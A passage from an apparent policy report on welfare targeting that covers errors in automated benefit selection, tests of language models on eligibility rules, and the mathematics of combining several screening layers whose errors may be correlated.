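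One family lost its card because the system had linked Syed Ali, a rickshaw driver, to a car owned by a man called Syed Hyder Ali. Whether or not the rule against car owners is a good one, the driver did not break it, so this was an execution error at the linking step. Officials then made it worse by trusting the software over the family's account.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. The state described them as fraudulent or ineligible claims and cited the money it had saved. In 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in the field. By July, officials had reviewed 205,734 applications for reinstatement and found 15,471 of the families (7.5 per cent) eligible.

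In Jordan, critics objected to the formula itself. The Takaful cash programme, which the World Bank helps finance, ranks applicants with 57 weighted indicators of income and wealth. In *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch argues that several of these indicators are misleading. Owning a car counts against a family even if the car is old and the family needs it to fetch water. Higher electricity use also makes a household look better off, although a poor family may use more because its appliances are old.

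If the data are accurate, these are specification errors caused by bad proxies. The World Bank defends poverty targeting as a way to direct limited money to the people who need it most, but that doesn't establish whether these indicators identify them. A few misleading cases don't prove that an indicator should be removed either. Car ownership can be a useful predictor on average and still give the wrong result for particular families, as every trait in a PMT does. To decide whether to keep an indicator, researchers would have to remove it and measure whether errors rise or fall.

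### Andhra Pradesh's Family Score

In September 2026, the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur announced the Family Score, an AI system it developed with the state government of Andhra Pradesh. The system estimates a household's social and economic condition from data the government already holds, without a new survey. According to Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026), the institute found that a combination of AI models can outperform conventional surveys at little extra cost.

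The announcement's key points don't report an exclusion or inclusion error. The claim is also hard to interpret without knowing the reference measure. If researchers treat a household survey as the truth, no model can be more accurate than the survey. So the institute must have judged both the model and the surveys against something else, such as a more detailed survey, or used "conventional surveys" to mean short questionnaires like those used for PMTs.

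A useful test would report exclusion and inclusion errors at a stated coverage, for households not used to train the models. It would also report them separately for families with few records, because a model could wrongly treat missing records as a sign of poverty or wealth. The Family Score depends on existing databases, so it could inherit the stale data found in South Africa and the wrong links found in Telangana, though no evidence yet shows that it has.

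### How common the faults are, and compared with what

A well-documented case proves that a fault can occur, but its frequency is harder to establish because the people who come forward are not a random sample. In Telangana, officials found 15,471 families eligible, equal to 7.5 per cent of the applications they had reviewed but only 0.8 per cent of all cancelled cards. The 0.8 per cent is a minimum, since officials had more applications to review and many families may never have applied. Families with a strong case may also have been the most likely to apply, so the true rate for all cancellations could be above or below 7.5 per cent.

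Wrongful payments are even less visible in such cases, because a family that receives a benefit by mistake has a reason to keep quiet. Lawyers and journalists are more likely to hear from a family that has lost its food, and most of the court evidence concerns exclusion alone. Development Pathways, a consultancy, puts erroneous inclusions in South Africa at 16.8 per cent and says erroneous exclusions were much more common.

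The cases do not show whether the previous method was any better. Officials who issued food cards by hand could also confuse two men with similar names, or sell a card to a family that did not qualify. South Africa's older grants, which used declared incomes, payslips and sworn statements, are not a close comparison for the SRD grant. Kidd and Athias found that the old-age grant missed 8 per cent of its intended recipients and the child grant 13 per cent, but those grants cover more than 70 per cent of old people and children and aim to exclude only the better off. The SRD grant has a much lower income threshold and serves adults whose earnings change from month to month.

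A fair comparison would apply the old and new methods to the same households and check both against a separate measure of need, as Aiken and colleagues did with phone data in Bangladesh. Before replacing a system, a government could run the new software for several months without acting on its results, and visit a random sample of the families for whom the two methods give different answers.

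## Tests of language models on eligibility decisions

An AI agent that decides who gets a benefit may have to recall the rule from its training, apply a rule the agency supplies, or rank households when told only to find the neediest. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others. Tests of recall and application measure execution errors because they compare the model's answer with a written rule, but ranking tests have no such rule.

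### Recalling the rule

Income limits for American benefits differ from state to state, so a model can give one state's limit for another. In *Right Number, Wrong State*, Feng (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Medicaid income limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in the 50 states and Washington, DC. Feng asked each model all 153 questions twice, without search tools and at its lowest reasoning setting. The models correctly answered 48 to 68 per cent of the questions about pregnant women and infants, but only 21 to 28 per cent of those about parents.

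Claude gave another state's current limit both times on 10 questions, and GPT did so on 25. For Indiana, for example, Claude twice answered 218 per cent of the federal poverty level, which is Kentucky's limit. Feng excluded answers that matched the state's own figure from an earlier year or under another reporting convention. Without those exclusions, the counts would have been 37 for Claude and 47 for GPT. Claude's answer of 41 per cent for parents in Oklahoma, for instance, matches Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018, so the model was probably out of date.

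An agent that uses the wrong income limit makes an execution error for every household whose income lies between that limit and the correct one. It refuses these households if its limit is too low and approves them if its limit is too high. Repeating the question often fails to expose the mistake, because GPT gave the same answer both times on 93 per cent of the questions and Claude on 77 per cent.

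An agency can avoid much of this problem by giving the model the rules. Levinson (2026), in *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI*, describes a pilot tool for caseworkers in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-benefit programme. The tool draws on federal regulations and parts of state manuals. Such a tool still has to find the right passage. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) reports that search systems that match words looked reliable on queries in an agency's own language but failed on applicants' plain language. Adding related terms to each query partly fixed this.

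The broadest public results on food benefits come from Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a set of 459 SNAP questions, 230 of which count towards the published scores. The model can search the web and ask a simulated client for more details. Another model grades the conversation against criteria approved by SNAP experts, about seven per question. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the 50 models listed, meeting 76.9 per cent of the criteria, and Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 74.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met about 67 per cent, while GPT-6 Sol, despite its higher version number, met only 57 per cent.

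In June, Vals AI compared models with and without web search and follow-up questions. On average, they met 28 per cent of the criteria with neither, 33 per cent with web search, 53 per cent with follow-up questions and 58 per cent with both. Some of the gain from follow-up questions is realistic, because a caseworker also learns more from an interview than from a single question. But in a sample conversation that Vals AI published, the simulated client's briefing included the correct answer, and the client pressed the model on the point it had left open, which few real applicants could do.

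The scores are also imprecise. When Vals AI compared the grading model with human experts on 124 criteria, the two agreed on 81 per cent. The grader failed 15 answers that the experts passed and passed 7 that they failed, so the published scores may be a few points too low. But an answer that meets six of seven criteria can still be wrong about whether the family qualifies. Models did worst on local office procedures that agencies had not published, on recent policy changes, and on questions that combined several rules.

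### Applying a supplied rule

Many benefit rules contain an exception to an exception. For example, a claimant must look for work unless she cares for a young child, but the exception lapses if someone else at home can provide the care. In *Confidently Wrong* (July 2026), Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested language models on 225 scenarios involving rules with varying levels of nested exceptions. They gave each model the full text of the rule and a list of facts about the applicant. All three work for Aethis, which sells a competing rule engine, so they had a commercial interest in finding errors.

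Ninety-nine of the scenarios came from UK citizenship requirements and 58 from an invented insurance policy. The most revealing 68 came from an invented law on spacecraft crews. Under that law, an applicant meets the flight requirement if

A or (B and not C) or D

where A means 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, B means being at least 60 years old, C means that the mission is orbital, and D means at least 1,000 flight hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time.

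Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly, and all seven of its errors were false rejections. Simpson and colleagues ran the seven scenarios it got wrong ten more times each and got no correct answers in 70 attempts, so an agency could not have caught these errors by running the model several times and taking the majority answer. The model made no errors on the 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement, which offered several routes to qualify but had no such chain of exceptions.

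The researchers then tried a prompt that warned about chains of exceptions and told the model to assess each exemption separately. False rejections fell from seven to four, but false approvals rose from zero to 20, and accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent. The wrongly approved applicants included one with 499 flight hours and others with expired medical certificates. Because the new prompt avoided three false rejections but added 20 false approvals, it would be an improvement on these scenarios only if a false rejection were more than 6.7 times as bad as a false approval. The trade-off could differ among real applicants, since the researchers chose many of these scenarios to be difficult. They also tested only this one prompt systematically.

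#### Changes under the same model name

When Simpson and colleagues repeated the test in April 2026, many of the errors had disappeared, although the model names, the prompt and the test software were the same.

| Model and rules | Correct in March | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |

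The April insurance test included 16 extra scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse, by two answers, which could be chance. Opus 4.6 improved, probably not by chance, because in March it had failed seven scenarios on every attempt.

Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to unannounced model updates, but they have no direct evidence of what changed, and their own software had caused problems before. They corrected one result because the software had cut off some answers and counted them as wrong, and they withdrew another because they could not reproduce it. Whatever the cause, accuracy measured in March did not reliably predict the accuracy a user of Opus 4.6 would have got in April. An agency that relies on a hosted model would need to rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly, including cases the model used to get right.

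Newer models also did better. Claude Opus 4.7 made no errors on the spacecraft or insurance scenarios in April. The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, on which Opus 4.7 made two errors, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made one each. All three wrongly approved the same claim, so using one model to check another might not have caught that error. GPT-5.4 answered all 20 correctly when the researchers set it to reason before answering.

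The Aethis engine scored 100 per cent on the original scenarios, but that score is weak evidence of its accuracy, because Simpson and colleagues defined the correct answers by the same formal rules that the engine ran. A fairer comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions. With a language model extracting the facts, the engine got 94.8 per cent right, compared with 92.6 per cent for Opus 4.7 alone.

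#### Looking up rules and checking answers

A model given a whole rulebook may still miss the relevant clause. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models look up parts of the rules as they worked on hard questions from *DeonticBench* (2026), which covers US federal taxes, airline baggage, state housing law and immigration appeals. This raised the best scores, but weaker models often did worse on numerical questions while using far more computation.

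Mistakes in an answer key or scoring software can also make a model look worse than it is. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public tests of rule application. In one set of tax questions, the program that produced the answer key did not follow an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Correcting the program changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. In another test, the scoring software deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Rescoring the same responses with corrected software raised the share accepted by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

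### Checking the reasons in a benefit notice

Researchers have also used language models to help check decisions an agency has already made. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system for checking notices from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's rules and the reasons in each notice into logical statements. A program called a solver then tested whether the statements could all be true together.

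One notice ended a single person's benefits because the person's gross income was too high. The record showed $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41, compared with a limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the rule. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the stated reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

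Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla repeated this test with 50 cases reconstructed from appeal decisions, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The system classified about 98 per cent of them correctly. It was less reliable at identifying which rule a reversed decision had broken, with scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A reversed outcome is an easy contradiction to find. If a county had counted unemployment benefits that ended last month, the notice would still be internally consistent and would pass this check. The system could therefore help an agency catch notices whose reasons do not support the decision, but it would miss many wrong decisions based on old or incorrect data.

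### Whether the applicant's writing changes the answer

Two applicants with the same income and family should get the same answer however they write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether they do, using 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They placed each conversation before a question that gave all the relevant facts about a person and asked whether that person was eligible for a US benefit. They compared how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" after conversations with people of different ethnicities, genders and ages.

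Both models tested, Llama3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), gave significantly different responses to different groups on some of the benefit questions. Qwen3 was much more sensitive to group than Llama3 on these questions. The study covered five subjects, including benefits, medical advice and legal advice, and some groups received different responses to more than half of the questions in a subject.

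With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The average gaps that Kearney and colleagues plot for gender and ethnicity are about 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a 50 per cent chance of "yes" by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Such a shift would change the decision only in close cases. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, so the way people write may not explain the whole effect. The researchers measured whether answers were consistent but didn't measure whether they were correct.

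An agency could reduce this risk by extracting the facts from an application before deciding on it. One model would extract income and family size from the applicant's message, and the decision step would use only those facts. Writing style could still affect what the first model extracts, but a caseworker can check an income figure against a payslip, which is easier than checking a judgement about eligibility.

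### Ranking households when the rule is vague

The most direct evidence on ranking comes from homelessness services in St. Louis, where far more households ask for long-term housing than caseworkers can place. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, collected from 2021 to 2024. Each assessment covered topics such as health, income and where the household slept. To keep the data confidential, the researchers ran two small models, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and DeepSeek (7 billion), on their own computers.

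The researchers showed a model two households at a time and asked which should have priority for transitional housing. They did this for about 40 per cent of possible pairs and combined the choices into a full ranking. They then repeated the whole procedure. The table shows the rank correlation between the two runs.

| Group | Llama-3, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
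| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Under the joint normal model used earlier, a correlation of 0.25 means that only about 31 per cent of the households in the top fifth on one run would be in the top fifth on the next, compared with 20 per cent under a lottery. Even at 0.48, the highest correlation in the table, the overlap would be about 43 per cent, so most places would go to different households if the agency ran the language model again. A PMT gives the same household the same score every time, even if its formula is inaccurate.

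The rankings also correlated weakly with the official scores. Correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.22 with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire score that more than a thousand North American communities have used, and from −0.03 to 0.16 with a second score based on risk and medical frailty. Random variation between runs explains only part of this weakness. If two runs correlate at 0.25 because each adds independent noise to the same underlying ranking, one run can still correlate at up to √0.25, or 0.5, with another measure. For single adults, Llama-3's correlation with the VI-SPDAT was about −0.18.

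The prompt may explain some of the remaining disagreement, because it described long-term housing as scarce without saying whether it should go to the household in greatest danger or to the one it would help most. In a separate test with ten pairs of households, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, only predictions of which households would become homeless again. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven tended to choose the one at lower risk. Each model was consistent, but they used different priorities where the prompt specified none. Members of the public had split in the same way in an earlier experiment.

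The researchers also tested whether the rankings predicted which households caseworkers had placed in intensive housing programmes. For each ranking, they calculated the chance that a household that was placed ranked above one that was not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For single adults, the figure was 0.69 for the VI-SPDAT, about 0.62 for Llama-3 and 0.52 or less for DeepSeek. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models did better than 0.57. The caseworkers' choices are an imperfect benchmark because they depended partly on which homes were free that week.

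These results are a warning about small models from 2024, and current models may rank households far more consistently. Better models are less likely to remove the differences over what "priority" means, because those come from the instruction. An agency that wants places to go to those at greatest risk has to say so in the instruction and define the risk.

### Rules written as code

An agency can have a language model translate the regulation into a program instead of asking it to decide each case. Staff check the program once, and ordinary software then applies it to every applicant. The same facts always produce the same decision, and updating the language model doesn't affect decisions unless someone rewrites the program. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, from the Beeck Center at Georgetown University, describes experiments with this approach for SNAP and Medicaid in 2025.

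*PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes a tool for mental health organisations that splits the work in a similar way. GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings from a conversation, and handwritten formulas estimate whether the person qualifies for each benefit. Staff can update the formulas when the rules change.

Some programming languages are well suited to legal exceptions. In Catala, a programmer writes a general rule with a list of exceptions, and the program applies the general rule only if none of the exceptions holds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test on French tax law in which 88.8 per cent of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote was syntactically valid. Such code follows the grammar of the language but may still misstate the law. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated four short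 rules into code. The researchers accepted three translations that ran and looked plausible, and discovered only while preparing the paper that all three contained errors of meaning.

#### A misplaced exception

Suppose that a household qualifies for a benefit if (a) an adult in it works, or (b) it has a child under six, unless another adult is free to look after the child. The exception belongs only to (b), so the correct program is

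worker or (young child and no free adult)

A model attaches the exception to both parts and writes

(worker or young child) and no free adult

Ten thousand poor households apply.

| Household | Number | Regulation | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, no free adult | 4,500 | Eligible | Eligible |
| Worker, free adult | 1,500 | Eligible | Refused |
| No worker, young child, no free adult | 2,000 | Eligible | Eligible |
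| No worker, young child, free adult | 500 | Refused | Refused |
| No worker, no young child | 1,500 | Refused | Refused |

The program rejects all 1,500 working households in which another adult, such as a grandparent, is free to provide care. Even if every eligible household received the benefit, the regulation would exclude 2,000 of the 10,000 poor households, an exclusion error of 20 per cent. The misplaced exception raises the error to 35 per cent. The first 2,000 exclusions are specification errors and the other 1,500 are execution errors. Running the program again would produce the same 1,500 rejections, whereas a careless caseworker might reject some of these families and accept others.

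Testing can catch the mistake if the test cases include the combination of facts that causes it. Working households with a free adult make up 15 per cent of applicants, so a random sample of 20 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If they made up 1 per cent, the chance would be 18 per cent. Testers can make sure the combination is included by writing a case for every possible one. Three yes-or-no facts produce eight combinations, but ten produce 1,024, so a long regulation needs a more selective set of tests.

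Testers also need to check the intermediate steps, because errors can cancel out. Xiao and Cai found a program that calculated a tax exemption for a woman who supported her father. It left out her own $2,000 allowance but counted her father's twice. The total of $4,000 was correct, so the program passed, but it would give the wrong total for a taxpayer with no dependants.

The correct answers used to test a program should come from someone other than the person who interpreted the rule for it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) tested programs that decide whether Korean companies count as small or medium-sized by comparing their results with 10,901 statuses that companies disclosed in their annual reports. When the size limits changed in 2015, a temporary provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. Adding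 that provision to Bae's own program raised its agreement with the companies' reports from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent.

A benefit agency could make the same mistake when a reform protects existing recipients for a few years. If the person who wrote the program and the person who wrote the test answers both overlook this protection, the program passes every test but wrongly removes those recipients. Bae also had four language models write the rules from different selections of the law. Supplying the right provisions appeared to help less when he judged the results by the companies' reports than when he judged them by his own reading, though he calls this finding exploratory.

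Once someone finds an error in a computer program, an agency that has kept its data can correct the code, rerun old cases and identify every household the program wrongly refused. This is much harder with a language model that decided each case separately, especially if its developer has since changed or withdrawn it.

### From a test score to the share of poor families missed

None of these scores measures exclusion errors. Simpson and colleagues gave the models complete facts, while a real agency has to get them from blurred payslips, bank statements and registers that may be months out of date. Even a model that applied every rule perfectly could not correct for outdated records like those in South Africa.

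The tests also include only people with recorded cases. The St. Louis households had already asked for help, and the Californian claimants had already appealed. People who never applied do not appear in the results, although non-applicants may account for much of the exclusion from South Africa's automated grant.

Comparing a model's decisions with the regulation cannot show whether the regulation reaches the poor. The official scores and caseworkers' choices in St. Louis do not show this either, because both are part of the selection system rather than separate measures of need. Researchers could test this by giving models the original documents of households whose consumption a survey had measured, including households that had not applied. They could then compare the models' decisions with the rule to count execution errors, and with measured consumption to count total errors.

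## When a second selector reduces errors and when it adds to them

An agency that doubts its selector can add a second one. A caseworker can review an AI agent's decisions, one model can check another, or a village meeting can correct a formula. The second selector may correct errors or add new ones, and the net effect depends on how the agency combines the decisions and whether both selectors make mistakes about the same households. Probability theory gives exact answers for simple cases. The error rates in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study, and the next section covers trials of real second selectors.

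### Who has to approve

Let eᵢ be the chance that layer i refuses a poor household, and fᵢ the chance that it approves a non-poor one. Suppose that every layer judges every household and that the layers make their mistakes independently. If every layer must approve, a poor household gets the benefit only when no layer refuses it. Writing ∏ for the product over all layers,

Exclusion error = 1 − ∏(1 − eᵢ)

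Share of non-poor households selected = ∏fᵢ

If one approval is enough, the roles reverse:

Exclusion error = ∏eᵢ

Share of non-poor households selected = 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ)

Under a majority vote among an odd number n of layers with the same error rate e, a poor household loses out when more than half of them refuse it:

Exclusion error = Σ C(n, j) eʲ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j layers out of n. For three layers this is 3e² − 2e³. Replacing e with f gives the share of non-poor households selected.

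In a hypothetical district with 200 poor and 800 non-poor households, each layer misses 10 per cent of the poor and approves 20 per cent of the non-poor.

| Rule | Poor missed | Non-poor selected | Households selected | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 20% | 340 | 47% |
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 0.8% | 152 | 4% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 278 | 30% |
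| One approval is enough | 0.1% | 48.8% | 590 | 66% |

Requiring every layer to approve nearly eliminates payments to non-poor households but almost triples the exclusion error. Accepting any single approval does the opposite. The majority vote reduces both errors compared with a single layer.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, studied the same choice for two managers screening investment projects. Under either rule, the firm accepts projects that both managers approve and rejects those that both refuse, so the rule matters only when they disagree. In the district, two layers would disagree on 36 poor households and 256 non-poor ones. Approving all of these is worthwhile only if refusing a poor household is more than 256 ÷ 36, or 7.1, times as bad as paying a non-poor one.

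In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis to larger panels. They showed that a majority vote is the best rule when reviewers are equally prone to both kinds of mistake and accepting every case would break even. With four non-poor households for each poor one, accepting every case breaks even when the gain from paying a poor household is four times the loss from paying a non-poor one. If the gain is larger than that, and reviewers wrongly refuse the poor more often than they wrongly approve the non-poor, the best rule requires a majority of reviewers to approve, or fewer.

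Combining the rules can also reduce both errors. Suppose four layers work in two pairs, and the programme selects a household if both members of either pair approve it. It then misses 3.6 per cent of the poor and selects 7.8 per cent of the non-poor. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough reviews arranged in this way bring screening arbitrarily close to perfect, even if each reviewer is only slightly better than random. Only the cost of reviewing then prevents perfect decisions. This result depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes.

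### A specification that every layer shares

Layers that apply the same eligibility rule do not make independent mistakes. Suppose the rule itself rejects 30 per cent of poor households, such as families with a large house and an earner who has fallen ill. Every layer refuses these families when it applies the rule correctly. Suppose also that each layer misapplies the rule to 10 per cent of the remaining poor households, independently of the other layers.

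| Rule | Calculation | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 30% + 70% × 27.1% | 49% |
| Majority of three | 30% + 70% × 2.8% | 32% |
| One approval is enough | 30% + 70% × 0.1% | 30% |

Extra layers can remove nearly all the execution errors, but layers that apply this specification cannot bring exclusion below 30 per cent, however they are arranged. The minimum may well be higher in practice, since the PMT in the earlier worked example missed 43 per cent of the poorest fifth.

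Some of the rejected families could still get in by accident. If each of three layers mistakenly approved 20 per cent of the households that the specification rejects, and one approval were enough, the benefit would reach 49 per cent of both the poor families wrongly rejected and the non-poor households correctly rejected, as in a lottery among all rejected households.

A layer with a different specification can lower the floor if it can approve families on its own. Suppose a village meeting recognises half of the families the formula wrongly rejects. If the meeting's approval is enough, the floor falls from 30 to 15 per cent. If both must approve, the formula still rejects all of these families, and the meeting may reject others.

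### Majority votes and the jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for adding voters in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem assumes voters choose between two answers, are each right with the same probability above one half, and err independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters, counting only odd numbers, and approaches 1. If layers of selection meet these conditions and each classifies 90 per cent of poor households correctly, a majority of three classifies 97.2 per cent correctly and a majority of five 99.1 per cent.

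Poverty tests often fail the requirement that each voter be right more than half the time when the household is poor. In Alatas and colleagues' Indonesian experiment, the PMT misclassified 30 per cent of all households, but it excluded 52 per cent of the poor and selected 18 per cent of the non-poor. If a programme could combine three such tests with independent errors by majority vote, it would misclassify about 24 per cent of all households and select about 9 per cent of the non-poor, but it would exclude 53 per cent of the poor. With tests that each miss 68 per cent of the poor, as the phone model did in Bangladesh, the majority vote would miss 76 per cent. The list of recipients gets shorter in both cases, so an agency would have to loosen each test's cutoff to benefit from the vote.

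Independence is also hard to achieve. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, replace Condorcet's independence assumption with the weaker assumption that jurors vote independently given the evidence. They also assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority then converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because adding jurors reduces only errors of interpretation.

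A benefit agency's evidence is the applicant's file. If an unemployed woman's file still lists her old job, as could happen with South Africa's outdated databases, every competent reader will refuse her. Treating households with misleading records as a separate group doesn't avoid the problem, because most checkers are wrong about that group and a majority vote makes the result worse.

Unanimity among readers of the same files is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are ineligible, and that 80 of them look ineligible from their files, as do 90 of the 900 eligible applicants. A very large panel of careful readers would refuse all 170, but only 80 of those, or 47 per cent, would be ineligible.

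### How far AI checkers share mistakes

Most pairs of layers share some mistakes but not all. In a simple model, three layers make a single common decision for a fraction c of households and decide independently for the rest. The correlation between any two layers' mistakes is then c. If c is 0.4 and each layer misses 10 per cent of the poor, the share of the poor excluded is 20 per cent when all three must approve, 5.7 per cent under a majority vote and 4.1 per cent when one approval is enough. Correlation moves the exclusion rate under every rule towards the 10 per cent of a single layer, so requiring unanimous approval does less harm than it would with independent layers, and giving households more than one chance of approval helps less.

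A smoother version appears in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). Model j makes a mistake when

Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

falls below a threshold. Here U is a factor common to all models, such as how misleading a case is, ξⱼ is noise specific to one model, and ρ sets how much they share. If each model misses 10 per cent of the poor and ρ is 0.5, the majority of an unlimited number of models still misses 3.5 per cent. Three independent models would miss only 2.8 per cent.

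Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k models with an average correlation φ between their mistakes is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

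independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent predicted for independent voters with the same individual error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions.

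*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on legal questions with an answer key. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but an agency would not know which one was right. If it approved every applicant whom at least one model approved, it would accept most eligible applicants, but it would also pay every ineligible applicant whom any model wrongly approved.

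Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This measure does not apply directly to yes-or-no decisions, where two wrong answers are always the same, but the findings suggest that buying a second model from another company does not guarantee an independent check.

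Kim and colleagues also simulated a case in which one approval is enough. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of the agreement between employers is presumably correct, since a weak candidate should rank low with all of them.

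The simulation resembles a country where several benefit programmes use the same data or software. If three programmes each miss 10 per cent of poor households and their errors are independent, 0.1 per cent of poor households miss all three benefits. If the programmes share every error, 10 per cent miss all three, although the average number of benefits per household is the same. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found on standard fairness datasets that sharing training data reliably made bad outcomes fall more often on the same people. The effect of sharing a large base model was mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm for every decision raises the risk of shutting the same people out of everything.

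### Checking only approvals or only refusals

Agencies rarely send every case through every layer of review. An anti-fraud unit may review only approvals, while an appeals office sees only refusals. If reviewers can only uphold or reverse the decisions they see, checking approvals can remove poor households but not add any, so exclusion either rises or stays the same. Exclusion can fall only through checks on refusals, which cannot raise it because they never remove a household.

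Suppose a second layer in the district reviews every decision of one kind, and that it is as accurate as the first layer and its errors are independent of the first layer's.

| Check | Poor selected | Non-poor selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 160 | 10% | 47% |
| All approvals | 162 | 32 | 19% | 16% |
| All refusals | 198 | 288 | 1% | 59% |

Checking approvals cannot increase the number of non-poor recipients. Their share of the list falls only if the checker removes non-poor households at a higher rate than poor ones. If the checker made the final decision on every household, the two errors would return to 10 and 47 per cent, because the first layer's decisions would no longer matter.

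Errors from repeated checks on approved recipients compound. If a programme reviews its recipients every month and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the eligible ones each time, 11 per cent of the eligible recipients will have lost the benefit after a year, unless some are reinstated. An appeals office could reinstate them, but not if it relies on the same faulty record, as could happen in South Africa's grant appeals.

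### How layers enlarge small differences

Average error rates can hide large differences between households. Suppose a poor family with complete papers has a 90 per cent chance of approval at each layer, and an equally poor family with messy papers has an 80 per cent chance. If three independent layers must all approve, their chances fall to 73 and 51 per cent, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 22. If one approval is enough, both chances are above 99 per cent.

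In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) call a classifier individually fair if the difference between any two people's chances of approval is no larger than the distance between them on an agreed measure of how different they are for the task. They prove that a set of individually fair classifiers can together violate this standard when one approval is enough, even if every classifier judges every person. Such a set exists whenever the measure places at least two people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1.

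The proof uses two identical classifiers that decide independently. If they approve two people with probabilities p and q, the gap between their chances of at least one approval is

|p − q| × (2 − p − q)

The second factor is larger than 1 whenever p + q is less than 1. With chances of 0.5 and 0.01, the gap grows from 0.49 to 0.73. If both classifiers must approve, the second factor is p + q instead, so the gap grows when both people have good chances, as with the two poor families. The theorem shows only that such failures are possible. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot establish whether the whole system is fair.

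They also show that giving people different numbers of chances can be unfair. If each application has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, a family that can apply twice has a 75 per cent chance of being selected, while an equally poor family that can apply only once has a 50 per cent chance.

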